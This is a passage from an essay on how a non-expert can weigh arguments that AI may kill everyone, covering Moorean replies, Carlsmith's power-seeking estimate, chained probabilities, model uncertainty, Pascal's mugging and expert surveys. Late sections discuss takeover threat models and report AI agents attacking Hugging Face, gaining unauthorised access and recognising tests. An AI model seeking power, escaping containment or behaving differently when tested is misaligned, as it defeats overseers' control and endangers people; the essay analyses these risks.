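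The reviewer then imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing and meet an argument against it that neither can fault. The argument surprises the expert more, so she may lose her knowledge, while the novice apparently keeps hers, even after seeing this happen to the expert. Fantl partly answers this by accepting that learning of an expert's failure to find a flaw is further evidence, which may destroy the novice's knowledge too. His view then protects only a novice who hasn't heard whether experts found a flaw.

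Avoiding evidence in advance is a harder problem for Fantl. He says that someone who heard many historians testify on television that George Washington was not the first president would no longer know that he was, so she could not ignore their testimony. But she did know it before the programme started, so by Fantl's principle she should have changed the channel. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology".

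Another worry is that people will use the principle when they only think they know. Fantl replies that people can misapply any true conditional this way. If a dish contains no peanuts, you can serve it to a guest with a peanut allergy, and this is true even though a cook who is wrong about the dish may kill the guest. Fantl is right about the logic, but a sensible cook reads the label however sure she is, because of the danger if she is wrong.

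### Motion, arithmetic and heaps

The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. To cross a room you must first get halfway, then cover half of what is left, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so nobody ever crosses a room. Philosophy Now tells how Diogenes the Cynic responded to a discussion of Zeno by getting up and walking about.

Diogenes did not show what was wrong with the argument. The usual modern explanation is that the stages take less and less time, so infinitely many of them fit into a few seconds, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. People had watched each other cross rooms long before anyone had a theory of infinite series, and not everyone is satisfied with this explanation. David Armstrong, whom Kelly quotes, thought that philosophers might still not have fully understood Zeno's arguments after 2,500 years, but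 that nobody should let Zeno persuade them anyway.

A proof that 1 = 2 has a flaw that anyone with school algebra can learn to find:

1. Let a and b be the same number, and not zero, so a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means that 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

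The mistake is in the fifth line. Since a and b are equal, a − b is zero, and dividing by zero is not allowed. A pupil who studies the proof for an hour without finding the mistake is still right to reject it. She can count one apple and two apples and see that they differ, without using any of the proof's algebra. Rationale Magazine uses a similar example, a hard-to-follow proof that 2 + 2 = 5, to illustrate Fantl's point about deceptive arguments.

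The sorites paradox (from the Greek word for a heap) is less comfortable, because philosophers have never agreed on what is wrong with the argument. Its premises are that one grain of sand is not a heap, and that adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a million grains piled up in front of you are not a heap, though anyone can see that they are. If the second premise is false, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers accept this and say that we can't know the number. Others say that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that the sand is a heap.

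A person can reasonably reject a conclusion even when experts can't agree where the flaw is, as long as they have strong enough grounds for denying it. But the premises have support too, which makes the case a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* makes the same point about a student who proves that his teacher can't set the surprise test she has announced. He rules out the last possible day, because everyone would see the test coming the night before, and then each earlier day in turn. Yet it is common sense that surprise tests are possible. Either answer would settle the matter if the other weren't so well supported.

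If the sorites stops early, at thirty grains, the premises are the same and the reasoning is no better, but the conclusion is that thirty grains are not a heap. The Moorean reply no longer works, because hardly anyone is sure whether that conclusion is false.

### What the reply can do against the AI argument

To answer the AI argument as Moore would, a reader needs a claim that she is surer of than the argument's premises. The obvious candidate is that humanity will survive this century. She may well believe this, but she can't confirm it by looking, as people could confirm motion when Diogenes walked about. To judge whether it is true, she has to think about what machines companies will build and how well anyone will control them, which is also what the premises are about. Moore's standard would require her to know that humanity will survive, and it is hard to see how she could.

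Kelly's limit applies to the AI argument too. The argument is partly philosophical, but most of its premises are about how training works, what future systems will be able to do and how companies behave when they compete. Observations can support or undermine all of these premises, and Moorean facts have no special protection against observations.

How much the reply can do depends on how strong the conclusion is. Suppose somebody tells the forum reader that AI is 99% certain to kill everyone. To reach that figure from the argument alone, she would have to be about 99% sure that all its premises are true together, with each "may" strengthened to "will". Informed people dispute every premise. She can remain less than 99% sure without showing that any of them is false, because she is much surer that she doesn't know the future that well.

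The usual argument concludes only that AI *may* kill everyone. To deny this, she has to hold that there is no serious chance of it. If she counts 1% as serious, she must be more than 99% sure that it won't happen, and she doesn't know the future well enough to be that sure either. So she can use the Moorean reply to reject the claim that doom is nearly certain, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that AI won't kill everyone, or help her choose between, say, a 3% and a 30% chance that it will.

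*Facts and certainty* (2018) describes how Russell let the sceptic deny that we have knowledge, but maintained that we can still speak of reasonable belief. The sceptic then has the harder task of showing that the balance of evidence doesn't favour what we ordinarily think. This concedes very little about pencils, since the remaining doubt doesn't change how anyone lives. Someone could make the same retreat about AI and say that the balance of evidence favours survival, but that would be true even if the chance of extinction were 10%.

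### The case for expecting the world to go on

One could object that this is too hard on forecasts. Everybody knows that it will be cold in Moscow next January. If a layperson could find no flaw in a stranger's argument for a heatwave that month, she would still be right to dismiss it almost as firmly as the proof that 1 = 2. Armstrong even thought we have Moorean knowledge that it is rational to learn about the unobserved from the observed, and that Hume's argument against such reasoning could not show otherwise.

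Humanity's long record of survival supports the expectation that it will go on. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and has survived ice ages, plagues and its own wars, as well as many confident predictions of the end. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed to happen on each of n occasions, its chance of happening on the next is 1 in n + 2. For extinction in the coming century, that gives about 0.03%. A novice's failure to fault an argument would multiply the odds by 1.5 at most, so her estimate should stay well below 0.1%. On this view, she can shrug off the AI argument without ignoring evidence, because she is giving more weight to 3,000 centuries of experience than to reasoning she is badly placed to judge.

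This argument is a good reason to start with a low credence, but the record is good evidence only about dangers that were present while it built up. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened people in all those centuries, so survival shows that they rarely kill everyone. None of those centuries had a machine more capable than people. Moscow is a safe bet because we know why its winters are cold and that those causes will still be there in January. Dodos had lived on Mauritius for far longer than 300,000 years when Dutch sailors landed in 1598, and they were probably extinct within about a century.

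The defender can use a better comparison by counting new technologies, none of which has wiped us out. If there have been a hundred important ones (the number depends heavily on who is counting), Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of doing so. That is some thirty times the first figure. The estimate also treats AI as one more technology, which someone who accepts the argument's first premise denies.

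## How probable a many-step argument makes its conclusion

One can roughly estimate the danger by counting past technologies, without examining the argument about AI. One can instead split the argument into premises, give each a probability and calculate what they imply together. The best-known attempt to do this is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He put the probability of the argument's conclusion at about 5%.

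### Carlsmith's six premises

His premises partly overlap with the six discussed earlier. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He asked how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did.

| Premise | His credence, given the premises above it | Product so far |
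|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
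| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A probability that assumes something else is true is a conditional probability, and the rule for combining two claims is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose it snows heavily on 10% of winter days, and a school closes on 80% of those days but rarely on other days. The chance that it snows heavily and the school closes on a given winter day is 10% × 80%, or 8%. Someone who instead multiplied 10% by the share of all winter days on which the school closes, say 9%, would get 0.9%, which is too low because heavy snow causes most of the closures.

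Carlsmith's 5% includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which he would count as a catastrophe, so it is not quite the chance that AI kills everyone. He left out disasters in which people misuse AI that does what they tell it. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without all six premises being true.

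By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. Both times he gave only the new overall estimate, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely.

He never claimed the figures were precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already concerned about AI.

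### Long chains and Nate Silver's mistake

The forum reader followed the argument for AI doom and found each step convincing. If the argument has six premises and she is 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, she should be only 53% sure that all six are true. At 80% each, that falls to 26%, and at 70% to 12%.

People tend to miss how fast a conclusion becomes less probable as steps are added, partly because a detailed story is easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely to happen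 together than one of them is to happen at all.

Yudkowsky complains of the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives a little under 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

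A low estimate in August may have been reasonable. Silver's error was to think that a candidate who had already surprised everybody four times would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage. Suppose, for comparison, that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The probability of six heads in a row is about 51%, because a two-headed coin always comes up heads. Treating every toss as an even chance would give 1 in 64. After five heads, the chance of a sixth is above 98%.

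One underlying fact may affect several of Carlsmith's premises. If an AI system's goals are very hard to control, power-seeking becomes more likely, and so does a failure to stop it. Someone who estimates the later premises while still half-imagining a world where control is easy will set their probabilities too low. People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. A person who never gives a premise more than 80% can't give a six-premise argument more than about 26%, however good it is, and a sceptic can lower the result further by adding premises.

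Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He attacked several such calculations, including Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had used conditional probabilities all along, and that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each step towards a purchase, which works much better than guessing the total. This is a good defence of multiplying, but a business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, while nobody has measured how often humanity keeps control of a superintelligence.

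Because of this worry, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5%. This is only weak support for the figure, since he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of his report, he also pointed out that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true.

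Another check is to estimate directly the probability that all the premises are true, and compare it with the product of the separate estimates. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports how a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, judged the six premises of his argument. Their median credences in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of these is about 0.2%, but the group's median for all six premises together was 1%. Some of this gap may come from the multiple-stage fallacy. It could also arise without any mistake, because the median of several people's overall estimates need not equal the product of their medians for each premise.

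Multiplying the conditional probabilities of an argument's steps is correct, so the dispute is about how well people estimate them. A novice shouldn't find a low product very reassuring if it comes from a long list of middling guesses. But if she never multiplies, she may assume that six plausible premises make the conclusion plausible.

### Several routes to the same disaster

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that disaster is the likely outcome. He thinks the argument should start from the things that must all go right to avoid disaster, rather than from the usual list of premises for why it would happen. Somebody has to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the system has to handle it safely, and somebody needs a plan for using it that stops others from destroying the world. He put the chance of ruin within our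 lifetimes above 90%.

If each of those three things has an even chance, given the others, humanity has a 12.5% chance of surviving. Soares makes survival look unlikely by listing what must go right, whereas Carlsmith's list of what must go wrong makes it look likely. Anyone who suspects that middling numbers made Carlsmith's estimate of the risk too low should also suspect that they made Soares's too high. A commenter in the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* discussion objected that giving catastrophe a 5% chance means being about 95% confident that it won't happen, which seemed like an awful lot. It is, but Soares's argument, with even chances, requires nearly as much confidence (87.5%) that catastrophe will happen.

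A disaster is more probable when several routes lead to it. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. But if all ten depend on the same failure, that chance may be hardly more than 5%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that people can inflate a probability by listing many routes, just as they can shrink one by listing many stages.

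It also matters what the routes lead to. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, lists many advantages that software has over human brains, such as speed, and argues that several of them would each be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. If that is right, it makes the premise about capability more secure, but not the premises about goals and control. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers different ways for AI to go badly, including a few people using it to concentrate power in their own hands. That possibility adds to the total risk from AI without adding much to the chance that AI kills everyone.

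### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these totals assume that the person who worked them out has understood the problem. The chance that an estimate rests on a mistaken argument or model is called model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for it. In their formula, C is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, in the loose sense that its premises and reasoning are good enough for its figure to be right:

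P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

They were thinking mainly of reassuring arguments. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Such flaws are not rare. One study estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

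Physicists have made such mistakes in assessing whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Before an American particle collider started up, a safety analysis found that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that, because the analysis had about 30 steps, even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong somewhere. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the safety argument. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for the gap and found that the risk was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist at the later Large Hadron Collider, who spoke of a chance of disaster below one in 10⁴⁰ (a 1 followed by 40 zeros).

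The formula works just as well on frightening arguments. Suppose an argument gives AI a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a reader thinks the chance would be 1% if the argument were unsound. If her credence that it is sound is 20%, her total is:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.108, or about 11%

If her credence is only 2%, her total is:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0198, or about 2%

The table also shows how the result changes with her background estimate, which is the chance she would give the catastrophe if the argument were unsound.

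| Credence that the argument is sound | Background 0.1% | Background 1% | Background 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 7% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 2% | 11% |

At 20%, the argument contributes ten percentage points, so it makes little difference whether the background estimate is 0.1% or 1%. At 2%, the argument contributes only one point, so the background estimate matters much more.

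The 7% row is for the novice who began with a credence of 5% that an argument was sound and then found that she couldn't answer it. With a background estimate of 1%, her credence in the catastrophe should rise from about 3.5% to 4.4%. Her failure to find a flaw justifies no larger rise, though she may feel that she has refused to take the argument seriously, because its conclusion was a probability of 50%.

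Even if she doesn't trust the argument, it would be a mistake for her to put the chance at zero, because she still has the background estimate and may trust the argument a little.

A reader should also be careful not to discount an estimate twice for the same doubt. Carlsmith's 5% already allows for a 60% chance that safe systems will not be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and he tried, "hazily" by his own account, to allow for his more general doubts too. A reader who lowers his figure because one of his premises may be false is repeating an adjustment he already made. She can still lower it if she thinks his whole approach may be misguided.

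### Where the background estimate comes from

Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest part of their formula to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. People usually estimate it from how often similar cases in the past ended badly. For AI, that estimate depends on which cases one counts as similar.

Many predictions of doom have failed. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. People have been very prone to believing that they live near the end, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of the latest group to think so.

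But every *extinction* forecast whose date has passed was bound to be wrong, because nobody would have been left to record a correct one. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the collider argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. Forecasts of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because people live to see whether they come true. Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine is therefore better evidence about alarming forecasts than Miller's, although Ehrlich wasn't predicting the end of humanity.

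Other warnings have been right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the people who warn about AI with Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers, who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle broke up soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board. Warnings from the people who build a machine may well be more reliable than preachers' warnings, but this comparison also needs care. *Challenger* is famous because the engineers were right, and hardly anyone remembers the warnings before launches that went well.

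The earlier comparison with new technologies gave about 1%. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as more like a new species will give a much higher estimate, because the rise of humans went badly for many other animals. Some people argue that the fate of chimpanzees depends on us because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive, but notes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas people can influence how AI does.

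A reader who can't decide between these comparisons could take a weighted average. Suppose she gives 70% of the weight to humanity's long record of survival, which implied a risk of 0.03%, and 25% to the record of new technologies. She gives the remaining 5% to the comparison with a new species, for which she guesses a risk of 20%. Her average is about 1.3%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the new-species comparison, which she trusts least.

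But if the argument she is judging depends on AI being like a more capable species, she shouldn't also include that comparison in her background estimate, because the formula uses the probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails. Without it, her average drops to about 0.3%.

### Pascal's mugging

Treating any chance of extinction as terrible enough to outweigh everything else, whatever the exact figure, leads to a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You almost certainly don't believe him. But the usual way to weigh an uncertain outcome is by its expected value, which is its probability multiplied by how good or bad it is. If you give his story one chance in a trillion, paying looks like the better choice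 as long as he threatens many trillions of people.

Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the French philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising larger and larger rewards in return. Pascal seems a fitting choice because he had argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

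The natural response is to ignore tiny probabilities, and Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends this as rational. People have to choose their own threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000, which by his figures was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it is hard to draw such a line anywhere. In a simplified version of their example, you are about to die but have a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten again and leaves you with 99.9% of your previous chance of getting them. After 10,000 swaps, you have about one chance in 22,000 of an extraordinarily long life and will otherwise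 die at once.

If you accept every swap, you are reckless. If you stop somewhere, you turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. You can avoid both only by denying that if ticket A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, which is also unattractive. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts the long shots because he thinks refusing them leads to even stranger commitments. For instance, people who refuse them may have to let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect.

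The AI argument doesn't need any of this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by noting that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those estimates may be too high, but even the 0.03% from humanity's record of survival is above Buffon's line, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

Tiny probabilities do arise when someone asks what her own actions can achieve. AI might have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a letter to her representative might still have less than one chance in a billion of preventing it. Similarly, Silver, Andrew Gelman and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. That didn't make the result unimportant or hard to predict. A person may be right that she can do almost nothing about AI, but that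 doesn't show the danger is small. A large danger also doesn't oblige her to devote her life to a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it.

Someone who counts the tiny chance that her action saves the world should also count the tiny chance that it destroys it. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. With AI there is usually some reason to expect an action to help, but it is not always obvious whether it will help or harm. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies, which might prevent some disasters but could also help a small group seize power.

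### Which premises the events of 2026 bear on

If AI is speeding up as much as Amodei reports, Carlsmith's premise that powerful systems will be possible by 2070 deserves much more than 65%. His premise about incentives also looks stronger now that companies are using agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Raising both premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the probability of his conclusion from 5% to about 10%. Capability results could raise it further only if they also made the remaining premises look more likely.

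Carlsmith thought very rapid progress would leave people less time to learn from early failures and correct them. That would make a failure somewhat more likely to get out of hand.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents bears on whether AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. In 2021 Carlsmith described "warning shots" that ought to worry people, such as AI systems that lie, break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. The attack fits that description fairly well. My guess is that such an attack is twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build than if they aren't. That ratio would raise Carlsmith's 40% for that premise to 57% and his original total to about 7%. Raising the premises about possibility and incentives to 100% as well would bring the total to about 14%.

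Some philosophers would say that the attack on one company falls far short of what the argument needs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), published before the attack became known, examines the common claim that AI systems will seek power because it would help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the argument's conclusion, its defenders have to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would disempower all of humanity to get what they want.

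However, some of Thorstad's own evidence looks weaker after the attack. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A system can describe good behaviour in a conversation and still behave badly during a long task, so such answers are weak evidence of what the Hugging Face agents' successors will do.

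Coxon's claim that models now routinely recognise tests bears on the same premises. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the danger requires some systems to know whether they are in training or in use. If Coxon is right, models now partly meet that condition, and a year without warning shots would be less reassuring than it used to be.

The events of 2026 provide much less evidence about whether a failure would grow until humanity lost control. Even the disaster that Amodei fears within a year would cause less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Warning shots can also lead people to fix things, as the calls for a slower pace after the attack suggest. Carlsmith was wary of relying on such reactions because people had known about climate change for decades without solving it.

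No event of 2026 bears directly on whether AI systems that had taken control would leave anyone alive. No incident can settle whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe if people survived, since that depends partly on values. The superforecasters were already more worried than Carlsmith that companies would build powerful systems and have trouble making them safe. Their overall estimate was lower because they gave only a 5% chance that humanity would lose control after a trillion-dollar failure, while he gave 40%. They were also less sure that such a failure would happen or that losing control would be a catastrophe. A superforecaster could therefore accept everything Amodei and Coxon reported, and most of her disagreement with Carlsmith would remain.

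## Choosing whom to believe when experts disagree

Carlsmith and the superforecasters judged the same six premises but disagreed about the conclusion. A novice can't settle their disagreement by going over the premises again, since she has good reason to distrust her own verdict on them, but she can try to work out whose verdict deserves more trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone can do this without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that might favour one of two experts who contradict each other: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He called the novice's prospects "decidedly mixed".

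### What a novice can learn from a debate

An argument can convince a novice directly if she can judge its premises and see that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she usually can't do this, because only an expert can check the premises that matter. But she may still learn something indirectly, since an expert who answers every point probably knows more than one who repeatedly has no answer. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

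This helps little with AI, because both sides have been practicing their arguments for years and each can answer most of what the other says. The forum reader also heard much of the case on podcasts and in interviews, from one guest at a time.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how an hour of such argument changed an audience's views. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people estimated the risk before and after the event. Confidence rose most among those who had known least about the subject. Of the 15 who had known a little, nine raised their risk estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised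 them.

The audience was unusual, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already in the 40–60% band before it began. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The experts had presumably heard most of it before, so they may have had nothing new to react to. Still, the novices changed their estimates more than the experts did and became more certain, although novices have more reason to doubt their own reaction to an argument. Some will have learned new facts, which is a good reason to change an estimate, but nobody learns in an hour how to tell whether the facts support the conclusion.

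### Counting experts

If most experts take one side, it seems sensible to join them. Goldman objects that a guru with a thousand obedient followers is still only one source. What a second opinion adds depends on whether the second expert would have noticed if the first had been wrong:

ratio for both experts = ratio for the first × P(second agrees if the first is right) / P(second agrees if the first is wrong)

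Suppose a novice gives a claim a 10% chance, and an expert is three times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing his support raises her credence to 25%. Support from a second expert who is just as reliable and reached his view independently raises it to 50%. If the second expert is instead a follower who agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, his agreement leaves her credence at 25%. Most real cases are between these two. If the second expert agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when he is wrong, his agreement raises her credence to 33%.

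In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list is long, but many of those who worry about AI met the argument in the same few books and forums, and they often know one another. Carlsmith admitted this about the people he talked to. A signatory who looked for a flaw in the argument, and would have said so if she had found one, adds much more to the case than one who signed because colleagues she respects had signed.

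The doubters aren't fully independent either. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. If that method is wrong for AI, it will mislead all of them together.

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. A doctorate certifies that its holder has learned what the university's experts think she should know. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, but no institution awards a qualification in predicting what a machine cleverer than people would do. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

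Some people with relevant training take AI risk seriously, unlike in the Velikovsky case, where all of them rejected the claim. But doubters can cite credentials just as well. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks a well-known survey exaggerated the danger.

### "But have they engaged with the arguments?"

People who worry about AI sometimes say that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have engaged with them share the worry. The economist Philip Trammell's essay *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* explains how this could be true even if the worry were mistaken.

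The people who hear the whole case for an unusual claim are mostly those who were impressed by its earlier parts, because the others lose interest and leave. Someone who is impressed enough by the opening case raises an objection, a believer answers it, and she decides again whether to continue. How strong each argument seems to her depends partly on its actual strength and partly on luck. Suppose 1,000 people start, there are five rounds, and each round convinces 70% of those still listening. About 240 people reach the last round, and it convinces 168 of them, so 70% of the people who have heard the whole case believe the claim. If all 1,000 had stayed for all five rounds, only the same 168, or 17%, would believe it, because each of the others found at least one round unconvincing.

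The believers will feel very secure, because most people who know the subject as well as they do agree with them, and any step a particular sceptic rejects is one that 70% of listeners accept. But the same filtering can produce such a majority for a false claim, so the majority is weak evidence. The proportion of the original audience that ended up convinced would be more useful, but an outsider seldom knows it.

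Trammell's argument doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Most fields lose doubters in a similar way. Few people who think climate science is worthless train as climatologists, for example, although climatologists make predictions that others can compare with the temperature record. The argument doesn't show that the dropouts are right either, since somebody who left after the first round has no informed opinion of the other four.

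It would be better to ask people who studied the whole case for some reason other than finding it convincing. Forecasting tournaments come fairly close to providing such a group, because the organisers recruit people for their track records on other subjects and then have them work through the arguments.

### What the surveys asked

The 5% figure that almost reassured the forum reader came from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that asks machine-learning researchers about the future of their field. In 2022 it contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. Of those who replied, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

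AI Impacts ran a larger survey in autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares, who used the same question at Harvard, report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

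According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts had emailed invitations to about 20,000 people, so roughly one in seven took part. Dietterich read the questions and declined. He thought many of them were based on the pessimists' point of view, for instance because respondents had to assume that machines had already overtaken humans. If others who find the danger far-fetched also declined, Trammell's filter applies here too, and the 5% is too high.

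The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. People this unsure about when a technology will arrive are unlikely to have precise views on whether it will kill people.

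Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and concludes that it mostly isn't extinction. This is compatible with the 5% estimate, because a researcher can give extinction a one in 20 chance and still spend more time worrying about disinformation, which she can see happening.

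Other estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the forum reader had just heard about, with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters. In November 2025 it launched a panel of 339 experts that answers new questions roughly every month. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Both projects defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of people alive within five years.

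| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

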